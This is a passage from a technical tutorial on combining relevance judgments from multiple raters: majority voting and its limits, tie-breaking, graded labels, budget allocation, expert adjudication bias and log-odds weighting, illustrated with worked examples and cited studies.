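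The ceiling is the share of items on which raters tend to be right, plus half the share on which they only guess. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem with this kind of limit, and described large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups". The theorem requires items on which raters beat chance by any given amount to be at least as common as items on which they fall below chance by the same amount. In the example above, accuracy of 0.8 is nine times as common as accuracy of 0.2, so the condition holds.

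Adding raters to a majority vote can make it less accurate, even when the average rater is right on most documents. If raters are right 95 percent of the time on the 60 percent of documents that are easy, and 40 percent of the time on the rest, which are slightly misleading, one rater is right on 73 percent of all documents. A majority vote of three raters is right on 73.6 percent, five on 72.6 percent and seven on 71.6 percent, and a very large panel would be right on only about 60 percent. This could happen in a web collection where many pages match the query's words but not its purpose.

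Dorner and Hardt (2024) note in *Don't Label Twice* that the formula overstates the gain from voting whenever accuracy varies from item to item, even if raters are better than chance on every item. If raters are 99 percent accurate on half the items and 61 percent on the other half, their average accuracy is 80 percent. The formula gives 89.6 percent for three votes, but the actual figure is 83.1 percent. The extra votes add almost nothing on the easy half and only a little on the hard half.

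Image labelling shows a similar levelling-off. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulates 2 to 18 raters who make realistic errors when labelling objects in pictures. Agreement rose steeply with the first few raters and flattened out beyond about six to eight. In an earlier study of cell images that the paper cites, labels inferred from non-pathologists stopped improving after about six raters per image. When the simulated raters followed two different conventions, a group split three against three agreed noticeably less than some smaller, united groups. The simulations measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they can't show which convention was right. Relevance raters who read a query in two ways would probably split similarly.

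### When few items are relevant

Majority votes can be highly accurate overall while many of their "relevant" labels are wrong. Suppose that 50 items in a collection of 1,000 are relevant and that each rater is right 90 percent of the time on relevant and non-relevant items alike. The majority of three raters is then right 97.2 percent of the time. On average, it labels 48.6 of the 50 relevant items as relevant, but also 26.6 of the other 950. About 35 percent of the 75.2 items labeled "relevant" are therefore not relevant. The figure would be 68 percent with a single rater, 14 percent with five and 5 percent with seven.

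Labeling every item in this collection "not relevant" would be 95 percent accurate, better than a single rater's 90 percent, so overall accuracy is misleading when few items are relevant.

According to Owen, Grofman and Feld, Condorcet assumed that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, under this assumption, majority rule makes the fewest errors. When relevance is rare, another rule can do better. At 5 percent prevalence, the odds that an item is relevant start at 1 to 19. If raters are 90 percent accurate, each vote for relevance multiplies the odds by 9 and each vote against divides them by 9. After a 2–1 vote for relevance, the odds are 9 to 19, so the item is still probably not relevant. After a 3–0 vote, they are about 38 to 1.

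When an odd panel of raters, each with accuracy $p$, labels an item "relevant" by a one-vote majority, the label is more likely to be wrong than right if the prevalence of relevant items is below $1-p$. This threshold is 10 percent for raters who are 90 percent accurate and 30 percent for raters who are 70 percent accurate. Many collections have a prevalence below 30 percent.

Requiring all three raters to agree before an item counts as relevant would raise overall accuracy in the example from 97.2 to 98.5 percent, and only 2.5 percent of the "relevant" labels would be wrong. But it would miss 27 percent of the relevant items, compared with 2.8 percent under majority voting. The rule might suit someone collecting clean examples of relevant passages, but not a lawyer who must hand over every matching document.

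Pooling reduces the problem, because documents that search systems rank near the top are relevant much more often than random documents. In the pools that Sakai and colleagues labelled, the topic writers marked 31 percent of the topic-document pairs relevant. At that rate, if three raters are each right 90 percent of the time, about 6 percent of their majority "relevant" labels would be wrong. The problem returns when a project labels documents further down the ranking or samples documents at random to check what the pool missed.

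### Panels with an even number of raters

Cournot noted that tribunals usually have an odd number of judges so that their votes can't split evenly. Many labelling projects nevertheless use two or four raters. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, two raters disagree on 42 percent of items ($2\times0.7\times0.3$, since either can be the wrong one), and four raters tie 2–2 on 26 percent.

The simplest way to settle a tie is to toss a coin. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) proves algebraically that, with this rule, $2m$ equally accurate raters are exactly as accurate as $2m-1$. This is because tossing a coin to break ties has the same effect on accuracy as removing one rater at random from the even panel. If the panel is tied, the remaining votes favour either side with equal chance. If it is not tied, the winning side leads by at least two votes, so removing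 one can't reverse the result. For example, if each rater is right 70 percent of the time, two raters together are also right 70 percent of the time, and four are right 78.4 percent, the same as three.

*An application of simple majority rule*, a paper on committees with an even number of voters, shows that Condorcet's model doesn't need an odd number. A second or fourth vote doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss breaks ties, but it does show which items are in doubt. A project can ask two raters first and a third only when they split. The result is always the same as if all three had voted, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At 70 percent accuracy, this takes 2.42 votes per item on average instead of 3. Stopping a five-rater panel as soon as one label has three votes takes about 3.9 votes instead of 5. In the ten-document example, only documents 3 and 9 would need a third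 vote.

Some projects use a fixed rule to break ties. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) takes a majority vote over the labels of eleven language models and gives ties to the label that comes first alphabetically. Eleven votes can't tie between two labels, but with three labels they can split 5–5–1. In the paper's task of classifying scientific citations, a tie between "background" and "method" would always go to "background". Unlike a coin toss, the rule gives the same answer every time, but it biases ties toward labels that come earlier in the alphabet.

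For relevance labels, the same rule would turn every tie into "not relevant", or 0. This is often sensible, because when two equally accurate raters disagree, their votes cancel out and the odds stay as they were before the vote. For most items in most collections, those odds favour "not relevant". The rule becomes a poor choice when missing a relevant document is worse than accepting a useless one.

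### Combining graded labels

Three raters grading on a scale from 0 to 3 can give three different grades, so that no grade has a majority. With more raters, one grade can have the most votes without having more than half, as when seven raters split 3–2–1–1. A project can take the mode (the most common grade), the median (the middle grade when the votes are sorted) or the mean. It can also collapse the grades to relevant and not relevant, before or after the vote.

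In the table below, grade 1 and above counts as relevant, as NIST counted it for whole documents.

| Votes | Mode | Median | Mean | Collapse first, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Relevant (3 of 5) |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Not relevant (2 of 5) |
| 0, 1, 3 | None | 1 | 1.3 | Relevant (2 of 3) |

Taking the mode of the first item's grades and then collapsing it to a binary label gives "not relevant", although three of the five raters saw some relevance. The mode treats grades as unrelated categories, so the votes for 1, 2 and 3 are not added together. The mean makes the opposite error on the second item, where two high grades pull it above 1 and the item comes out relevant although most raters gave it a 0.

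With an odd number of raters, the project can convert grades to yes-or-no labels before or after taking the median and get the same result. This is because the median is at or above the cutoff exactly when more than half the grades are. The median is therefore convenient for a collection that needs graded labels for some measures and yes-or-no labels for others.

The median also works well when raters err in both directions. Suppose an item's true grade is 2, and each rater gives a 2 with probability 0.6, a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 3 with probability 0.2. Three raters give three different grades 14.4 percent of the time, and the median is then the correct 2. Overall, the median is correct 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for the mode if the project breaks three-way ties at random.

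The median loses its advantage over the mode at the ends of the scale. If the true grade is 0 and the same raters err upwards to 1 or 2, three different votes have a median of 1. The median is then right 64.8 percent of the time and the mode 69.6 percent. Since most documents in a search collection are a 0, a project that uses the median will create some false 1s. It can reduce their effect by treating 1 as not relevant when it converts the grades to binary labels, as NIST did for passages.

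The mean keeps the most information and suits later calculations that can use fractions. But it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and on NIST's passage scale the step from 0 to 1 only separates off-topic passages from on-topic ones. One careless rater can also distort the mean more easily than the median or the mode. A single 3 among four 0s raises the mean to 0.6 and leaves the median and the mode at 0.

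### More items or more votes per item

A project that can pay for 3,000 labels may collect one for each of 3,000 items or three for each of 1,000. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the common habit of taking three to five labels per item to research on training machine-learning systems, which has different needs from testing them. They studied how to divide a fixed budget when the aim is to find out which of two systems is better, as did Dorner and Hardt.

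Dorner and Hardt studied systems that sort items into two classes, such as a filter that decides whether a document is relevant. They proved that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better system. Suppose the better system's true accuracy is higher by $\varepsilon$, and labels are right with probability $q$. In the simplest case, where the systems and the raters err independently, the better system's expected lead on the test is $(2q-1)\varepsilon$ per item. Wrong labels shrink the lead but don't reverse it. A majority vote of three makes the labels more accurate and enlarges the lead by a factor of

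$$\frac{2P_3-1}{2q-1}=1+2q(1-q),$$

which is 1.42 at $q=0.7$ and never more than 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items shrinks the random error relative to the lead by a factor of $\sqrt3$, about 1.73. So the extra items win. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it rests on loose bounds. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses a sharper result about rare events, and their numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found one label best for small budgets as well.

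Single labels are misleading when the aim is to measure how accurate a system is, not just to find out which system is better. If labels were 80 percent accurate and their errors were independent of the system's, a system that is right on 90 percent of items would appear to be right on 74 percent. With three votes per item, the figure would be 82 percent. Extra votes are also worthwhile when new items cost a lot to obtain, for example when someone has to write each new query and describe the need behind it.

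The theorem can also fail if the labels are less accurate on the items that the better system gets right than on those that the worse one gets right. This is a real risk in search. Clough and colleagues saw something like it when their crowd workers did worst on the better of two search engines. One label per item could then favour the wrong engine, and collecting more items would only make the mistake more certain. Several votes per item can help if the raters are still better than chance on those items. Otherwise, the project needs different raters.

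Pandita and colleagues simulated the case of more than two classes, which Dorner and Hardt had left open. They drew raters' answers from distributions fitted to five sets of real labels, on subjects such as offensive comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. One system answered from the same distribution as the raters, and the other from a distorted version of it. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which they could reliably tell the two systems apart.

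When they scored the systems against the most popular label, the best number of raters per item was one on three of the five datasets, two on a fourth, and 100 on the fifth, which had twelve categories. In further simulations where some categories were more common than others, the best number rose with the number of categories: one rater for two categories, two for three, four for four, ten for five and 80 for twelve. A four-grade relevance scale may therefore justify more votes per item than a yes-or-no label.

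The trend is more useful than the exact numbers. With a budget of 500 labels, using a hundred raters per item leaves only five items, too few for a search engineer to trust the test. The simulated systems also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, which a search engine normally doesn't do. Pandita and colleagues did not have the money to check the results against newly collected labels.

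When they compared the systems' answers with the full spread of the raters' votes instead, the best designs had between 40 and 240 raters per item, with total budgets no larger than those for the most popular label. Having that many raters makes sense if a project wants to know how divided people are about a document, because one vote can't show a division.

Both studies ignore the fact that in real labelling the same person labels many items. A generous rater is generous throughout, so 100 labels from one person carry less information than 100 labels from 100 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account when calculating how many labels a reliable comparison needs. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments, and the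 total budget rose too. For a small team of relevance raters, this is a reason to spread each rater's work over many queries, so that one person's habits don't decide all the labels for any query. However, Kutlu and colleagues' crowd workers did better when they stayed with one topic.

Newer evidence on real votes also favours more items over more votes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations labelled for emotion to measure how much each extra vote on an item improved a forecast of the panel's labels. The second extra vote improved the forecast only 32 to 38 percent as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on fewer of them in all 15 budget settings, and in 14 the difference was statistically significant. Emotion labels are more subjective than most relevance labels, and the paper warns against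 treating the result as a universal rule.

Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item for a small sample, to correct the instructions and the choice of raters, and then collecting single labels for the rest. That is a good default for a search collection with yes-or-no labels and many systems to rank. If people will use the labels one by one, for instance to show users which documents answer a question, every item needs several votes, because mistakes in individual labels don't average out.

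## Breaking ties with an expert's vote

Raters A and B disagree on documents 3 and 9, so counting votes cannot settle those labels. Projects that start with two raters will have many such ties. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time, the two will split on 32 percent of yes-or-no labels. Projects usually break ties by tossing a coin, asking another non-expert, asking an expert, having the raters discuss the item, or appointing an adjudicator who may overrule everyone.

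### Ways to settle a split

A coin toss needs no extra labelling, but it leaves the labels only as accurate as a single rater's. Adding a third non-expert gives a majority vote of three. On a graded scale, the distance between the votes also matters. *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-Hoc Text Retrieval* (2024) uses documents in Tetun, a language of East Timor, that five students labelled on a four-grade scale. The researchers applied one tie-break rule to every tie, then found on closer inspection that some ties were between grades 0 and 2 or between 1 and 3. A rule that picks between grades 2 and 3 does little harm. A tie between 0 and 2 suggests that the raters understood the query differently or that some of them missed something, so someone should read the document again.

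In the expert design, the expert reads only the split items, which are documents 3 and 9 in the ten-document example. If the expert marks document 3 relevant and document 9 not relevant, the reference labels are relevant for documents 1, 2, 3 and 10 and not relevant for the other six. The expert decides two of these labels, and the other eight come entirely from A and B.

Discussion catches slips well, because one rater can point to a sentence that the other overlooked. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of how safely AI tutors behave, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements in the first two stages, and a senior researcher chose the label if they could not agree. In the third stage, three workers voted on each item, and the senior researcher decided only when all three gave different labels, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people separately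 checked the work of AI coding systems, and any two disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the judgments. Their majority vote differed from the consensus evaluation on about 5 percent. That comparison treats the consensus as correct, but a confident rater can talk a colleague out of the right answer during discussion.

An adjudicator has more freedom than a tie-breaking voter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When the two differed, a senior haematologist saw both answers and could adopt either one or write a new one. With yes-or-no labels, a split item has no third answer, so this freedom matters only if the adjudicator also reads items on which the raters agreed. On graded scales, an adjudicator can also settle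 a 0 and a 2 with a 1.

### Two non-experts and an expert

Suppose that two non-experts are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, and that an expert is right with probability $q$ on the items that divide them. Both non-experts are right with probability $p^2$, and the project accepts their label. They split with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the expert then chooses correctly with probability $q$. The labels are therefore right with probability

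$$p^2+2p(1-p)q.$$

At $p=0.8$ and $q=0.95$, this is $0.64+0.32\times0.95=0.944$, and the expert reads 32 percent of the items. The table compares this design with two cheaper ones that use the same expert.

| Accuracy of each non-expert | Share of items that split | Coin toss | Third non-expert | Expert on split items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.889 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.944 |
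| 0.9 | 18% | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

An expert who labelled every item alone would be right 95 percent of the time. The combined design beats the lone expert only if $p^2+2p(1-p)q$ is greater than $q$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}>q.$$

The left side is the chance that two non-experts who agree are right. It makes sense to accept their shared label only if this chance is higher than the expert's own accuracy. If the expert is right 95 percent of the time, the combined design is slightly worse than the expert alone at $p=0.8$, where the left side is 0.941, and better at $p=0.9$, where it is 0.988. The two are equally accurate when the non-experts are right about 81 percent of the time.

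The combined design may still be worth choosing because it can be cheaper. If an expert label costs as much as $k$ non-expert labels, the design costs $2+0.32k$ per item at $p=0.8$, which is less than the expert alone when $k$ is above about 2.9. The crowd workers in the UK National Archives comparison were paid little enough for the combined design to be cheaper, but if they had been paid $12 an hour, the expert alone would have been cheaper and, with these accuracies, more accurate.

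If non-experts are cheap enough, extra votes from them can also replace the expert's vote. A majority vote of five non-experts who are each 80 percent accurate has an accuracy of 0.942, and stopping as soon as one label has three votes takes about 3.6 votes per item on average. This is cheaper than calling in the expert once $k$ is above about 5. The calculation understates the expert's advantage when non-experts lack the knowledge to judge a document.

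Some projects have the expert read everything and count the expert's vote as one of three. Two non-experts who agree still outvote the expert, so the labels are the same as if the expert had read only the items on which they split. At $p=0.8$, the expert reads more than three times as many items, and the project gains only a record of where the expert disagreed with both non-experts. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, which the next section explains, would let an expert with 95 percent accuracy overrule two non-experts with 80 percent accuracy.

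Projects with three raters can also send 2–1 votes to an expert, since a one-vote majority is no more reliable than a single rater. Experts often overturn such votes. In Koomullil's study of grant texts, adjudicators disagreed with the majority on 53 of 152 split texts.

The formula overestimates the expert's accuracy on split items, because raters tend to split on hard items. In the study by Moll and colleagues, the oncologists gave the same answer to 83 percent of the simplest questions and 61 percent of the most complex ones, so complex questions were overrepresented among the splits. Suppose that half the items are easy and half are hard. The non-experts are right on 95 percent of the easy items and 65 percent of the hard ones, and the expert on 99 and 91 percent. Their averages are still 80 and 95 percent, but the expert is right on only about 92 percent of the split items. The combined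 labels are right 91.7 percent of the time, compared with the 94.4 percent that the averages suggest. Most of the loss comes from items on which both non-experts are wrong, which rise from 4 to 6.25 percent of the total.

### Mistakes that nobody re-reads

A tie-break cannot correct a label that both raters got wrong. At $p=0.8$, these agreed errors affect 4 percent of all items, compared with 1.6 percent for the expert's errors on splits, so even a perfect expert would raise the accuracy only to 96 percent. If A and B both misjudged document 5, the error remains because the expert reads only documents 3 and 9, where they disagreed.

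The problem gets worse when people use the labels to test a system and let the system's answers decide which labels to review. Suppose that an engineer wants to know how often a relevance filter is right. The engineer compares the filter's answers with the first raters' labels, sends the disagreements to an expert, and corrects each label that the expert rejects. Suppose also that the expert is always right. The filter then gets credit for every item it judged correctly, because either the first label was correct too or the expert corrected it. It also gets credit for every item on which it made the same mistake as the first raters, because nobody looked at those. So

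$$\text{measured accuracy}=\text{true accuracy}+\text{rate of shared errors}.$$

A filter that is right on 90 percent of items and shares the first raters' mistakes on another 5 percent will have a measured accuracy of 95 percent, so half its errors go uncounted. This bias can also reverse a comparison. A second filter that is right on 92 percent of items but shares the raters' mistakes on only 1 percent will score 93 percent and appear worse. A filter trained on labels from the same raters, or from people like them, will probably share many of their mistakes, and so its measured accuracy will be inflated the most.

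Medical laboratories have long argued over the same practice, which they call discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and run a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. In its 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic studies, the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, warned against using the revised results. In its worked example, the new and old tests agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9 percent), and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. Correcting the old results accordingly raises the apparent agreement to 219 patients (99.5 percent). Running the perfect test on all 220 patients shows that the new test was right on only 212 (96.4 percent), because the 219 include seven patients on whom both tests were wrong.

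The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. With nine disagreements, the coin would on average raise it to about 98 percent. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) also say that discrepancy analysis is not usually recommended, because its estimates are biased.

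The practice continues, though some laboratories now handle it more carefully. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for brain infections with established tests on 1,664 samples. The new test found 85.4 percent of the infections that the established tests had found. The figure rose to 95.3 percent after the researchers investigated the 62 discrepant results, and they published both numbers. The established tests probably had produced some false alarms, but nobody re-tested the nearly 26,000 results on which the tests agreed, so the higher number is hard to interpret.

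Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, sent the samples on which their two tests disagreed to an independent laboratory that did not know the earlier results. They reported its findings separately and left their main figures unchanged. They also declined to say which of the two tests had been wrong, since the third test was run only on the disputed samples. A search project can likewise publish its system's score against the original labels and describe the expert's review alongside it.

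### Reading a sample of the agreed items

The expert has to read some of the agreed items to find out how many are labeled wrong, but a random sample is enough. Suppose that two raters, each right 80 percent of the time, label 1,000 items. They split on about 320 and agree on about 680, of which about 40 are wrong. The expert reads the 320 splits and 100 of the agreed items, mixed together so that the expert cannot tell which are which. The sample will contain about six errors, which suggests an error rate of between 3 and 12 percent, or roughly 20 to 85 wrong labels among the 680. That range is wide, but a project that had assumed its agreed labels were nearly perfect would learn otherwise. If the expert found no errors in the sample, up to about 3 percent of the agreed labels could still be wrong.

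The same method corrects a system's score. If a filter and the first raters agree on 850 of 1,000 items, the expert can read a random 170 of the 850. If the expert finds 10 shared errors in that fifth, the full 850 should contain about 50, which lowers the measured accuracy by 5 percentage points. For unbiased estimates, the FDA requires a re-reading of at least some agreed cases and a resolver that is a true reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found several published methods that sample agreed cases, but say more research is needed on whether these remove the bias. The correction is sound if the sample is random and the expert is perfect, but real experts make mistakes, and the sample can't reveal errors that the expert shares with the first raters.

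For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that involve several images, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5 percent of the annotated or revised examples every week, without knowing who had annotated them. They drew the sample evenly across problem types, difficulty levels and sources, so that errors concentrated in one type of problem would show up.

Moll and colleagues accepted, without re-reading them, the answers to the 326 of 500 questions on which the oncologists agreed. The haematologist's review settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the other 31. They then tested an AI system on the remaining 469 questions. The haematologist reviewed the 115 answers that differed from the reference. In 11 cases the system was right and the reference wrong, and in 39 both answers were defensible. Counting only the remaining clear mistakes, the researchers put the system's error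 rate at 12.2 percent, close to the 13.6 percent of questions on which the oncologists had disagreed in substance. But nobody reviewed the 354 answers that matched the reference, and some of those may be wrong, so the system's true error rate could be higher.

A project can also choose which documents the expert reads by a rule other than disagreement. In *Mix and Match*, Kutlu and colleagues tested this on two TREC collections that had both crowd and NIST labels. In one method, NIST assessors labelled the documents that search systems ranked highest, which affect the systems' scores most, and the crowd labelled the rest. On the 2014 Web Track collection, this worked better than dividing the documents at random. It did not on a 2009 collection, where the crowd's majority matched NIST less often, 65 percent of the time.

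In the other method, the assessors took the topics on which the crowd and NIST agreed least. The resulting ranking of systems reached a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the all-NIST ranking, the usual threshold for a reliable comparison. To reach it, the assessors had to do 15 to 20 percent of the labelling in the 2014 collection and 55 percent in the 2009 one. In a real project, nobody knows in advance which topics these are. But spreading the sample of agreed items over all the topics can show where the crowd is consistently wrong, and those topics can then go to the expert.

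### An experiment with 834 disputed passages

Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections for *Beyond Majority Vote*, and asked people to find the factual errors. Finding errors is a different task from judging relevance, but both depend on noticing one important sentence among many ordinary ones. The 20 first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical jobs, and AI researchers. They marked whether each section of an answer, usually a paragraph or a list item, contained an error.

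At least two annotators read each of 1,741 sections with factual claims. Pairs of annotators gave the same label about 85 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15. A later section explains how both can be true. The annotators disagreed on 402 sections and were unanimous on the other 1,339, but they unanimously reported an error in only six.

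The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5, check the sections, and sent 834 of them to adjudicators.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| The first annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the model reported an error | 389 |
| The researchers had asked a chatbot to plant an error, and nobody found one | 35 |
| Only the annotators reported an error | 8 |

Two kinds of adjudicator read every section. The 21 medical experts, general practitioners paid $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, looked for published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

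Judged against the medical experts' decisions, a single first-pass annotator found only 21 percent of the errors. The medical professionals among the annotators found 12 percent, the students 22 percent and the AI researchers 37 percent. The groups read different sections, so this comparison is rough. The professionals may have missed the most because, unlike the students and researchers, they did not have to look up at least one source per answer.

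Adjudication greatly changed how good the model appeared. Precision is the share of the model's reported errors that the reference labels confirm, and recall is the share of the errors marked in the reference labels that the model found.

| Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | 2% | 83% |
| First-pass labels plus medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| First-pass labels plus fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

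The model's answers are the same in all three rows. A team with only the unanimous labels would have dismissed the model as a source of false alarms. In the first row, the model found five of the six unanimous errors, a recall of 83 percent.

The figures after adjudication are biased in much the same way as those from discrepancy analysis, mostly in recall. The adjudicators read nearly every section that the model had flagged, so the precision is as reliable as their judgment. But they never read the roughly 900 sections that neither the annotators nor the model had questioned. Any errors there are missing from the reference labels, which makes the model's recall look better than it is.

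Cecil and Freedman measured the effect on systems that had not helped choose the sections. They ran GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times on the same task, without adjudicating the new answers. Against the medical experts' labels, the new GPT-5 runs had a median precision of 82 percent and recall of 67 percent, and Gemini had 83 and 59 percent. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors that no adjudicator had seen, so these precision figures are likely too low, and a reference set built this way favours the systems that helped build it.

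The adjudicators also disagreed with one another. Two medical experts read 114 of the sections and agreed on 81 percent, but their alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67 percent of 203 sections. If the medical experts' errors were independent, 81 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 89 percent of the time. If they shared some errors, each would be right less often. With a $q$ of 0.89 in place of 0.95, two non-experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, plus an expert who breaks ties, would produce labels that are 92.5 percent accurate. Cecil and Freedman recommend treating adjudicators' verdicts as another view of the data rather than as the final truth. Their adjudicators read only disputed sections, so how well they would agree on ordinary ones is unknown.

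To see whether the problem was limited to their own data, the researchers also applied the model to MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers that experts had labelled for errors. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that the model had flagged but that counted as correct in MedExpert, and found errors in 51. Some of these errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's scope, such as how an answer classified a cheese. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a test in pregnancy.

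### What the expert sees

The medical experts in this experiment gave a first verdict before they saw anyone's comments. They reported an error in 65 percent of these verdicts, needed more research in 12 percent and found no error in 22 percent. After they read the comments from the annotators and the model, the share of "error" verdicts rose to 85 percent. The experts changed nearly all their "needs research" verdicts and more than a third of their "no error" verdicts to "error".

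The comments clearly helped experts who lacked a fact, but the procedure also pushed experts towards finding errors. Annotators wrote comments only when they had found an error, so the experts read arguments for only one side. The survey then asked experts who had not already reported an error to judge the section as if the comments were correct, but it did not prompt experts who had wrongly reported an error to reconsider. The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence, still confirmed errors in about 75 percent of their judgments, so most of the reported errors were probably real.

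*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, has a similar weakness. Its annotators re-read only the items on which they and a language model had disagreed, after seeing the model's label and its reasons. The paper presents the result as a check on whether the model's labels were acceptable, and warns against reading it as an independent measure of agreement. Hwang and colleagues' near-experts often switched to a model's label after seeing its reasons, which is another reason for caution.

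It is safest to ask the expert for a first label before showing any votes, and then to show the raters' reasons on both sides. The expert can then confirm or change the label, and the team keeps both answers. If many first labels change, the team should check whether the raters' reasons contained facts the expert lacked or were merely persuasive.

An expert who knows that every document in the pile is disputed may also guess that about half are relevant. This is usually a bad guess, because a disagreement between two equally accurate raters gives no evidence either way. If one document in ten in the collection is relevant, about one disputed document in ten is too. Adding documents the raters agreed on makes it harder for the expert to guess like this.

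### Keeping records and revising the instructions

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators separately answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 customer-service conversations handled by an AI system. They differed on at least one question in 62 of the conversations and settled these differences in a meeting. Im published unusually complete records, including the original labels and the reason for every adjudicated label. One annotator was Im and the other was a colleague who had not helped design the study, so the discussion was not between equals.

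Measuring agreement requires the original votes, because adjudication leaves only one label per item. Later users can also use those votes to apply a different rule, such as counting a document as relevant if any rater accepted it.

Recording why raters disagreed helps show which splits matter. In the study by Moll and colleagues, the haematologist sorted the 143 adjudicated answers into categories. In 39 percent, the two answers meant the same thing in different words or formats, and in 36 percent one oncologist had made an error that would not affect treatment. Only 12 answers, or 8 percent, involved a disagreement that could have changed a patient's care. A search project that kept similar notes might find that many of its splits come from the wording of the grades, which it can fix without hiring anyone.

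Experts also need an option for when they cannot tell. For *NeuCLIRTech*, assessors could choose "Unable to judge" when a document did not display, and the researchers ignored those labels. Ignoring them is sensible for a technical fault, but riskier when the expert has read the document and still can't decide, because the hardest items then drop out of the test. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results will probably bias the estimates, and suggests calculating the results twice, counting the unclear cases once as positive and once as negative.

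Both oncologists had declined to answer almost all of the 31 questions that Moll and colleagues excluded. Their AI system matched the reference on 79.6 percent of the other 469. Its score on the full 500 would have been 74.7 percent if it had got all 31 wrong and 80.9 percent if it had got them all right. A search project can safely leave out unclear documents when its results barely change between these two calculations.

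When raters repeatedly split on the same kind of item, the instructions are usually at fault. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a senior expert settles each split, and the team rewrites any standard that raters keep disagreeing about. When well-informed experts still disagree for good reasons, the team asks a larger group of experts, and takes a majority vote if they cannot agree either. A label chosen by that vote records what most of the group thought, so the project should store the vote count with it.

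New instructions can also make raters agree more without making their labels more reliable. Im's two annotators gave the same answer on only 65 percent of 120 conversations when asked whether the AI system had followed company policy. They met once, agreed to judge the final outcome and ignore missteps that the system had corrected along the way, and then separately relabelled all the conversations. Agreement rose to 74 percent, but kappa was still only 0.31. Both annotators were now answering "yes" more often, and two people who mostly say "yes" will often agree by chance. After rewriting its instructions, a project should have its raters independently relabel a sample, including items they had agreed on, because they were answering a slightly different question the first time.

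## Weighting raters by how accurate they seem

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one, which is why a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 does better alone than in a vote with two others at 0.6. A weighted vote gives better raters more say. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush found the best weights in 1982. If raters err independently and the project knows each rater's accuracy $p$, the most accurate rule is to give each rater the weight

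$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

add up the weights on each side, and pick the heavier side.

To see why, suppose a document is as likely to be relevant as not. Each independent vote multiplies or divides the odds of relevance by $p/(1-p)$, so it adds or subtracts $\log(p/(1-p))$ from the log odds.

| Accuracy of the rater | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

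In the example, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best rater outvotes the other two together, so the labels are right 90 percent of the time. Five raters with an accuracy of 0.6 can't outvote one with 0.9, but six can. An expert at 0.95 outvotes two non-experts at 0.8, whose weights add up to 2.77, but not two at 0.9, whose weights add up to 4.39. This is the same threshold that decides whether an expert should overrule two non-experts who agree.

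With three raters, weighting changes a label only if one weight is larger than the other two combined. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs two others who are as accurate as each other only if both are below 0.75. For a panel with accuracies of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the weighted vote and the majority vote always give the same label.

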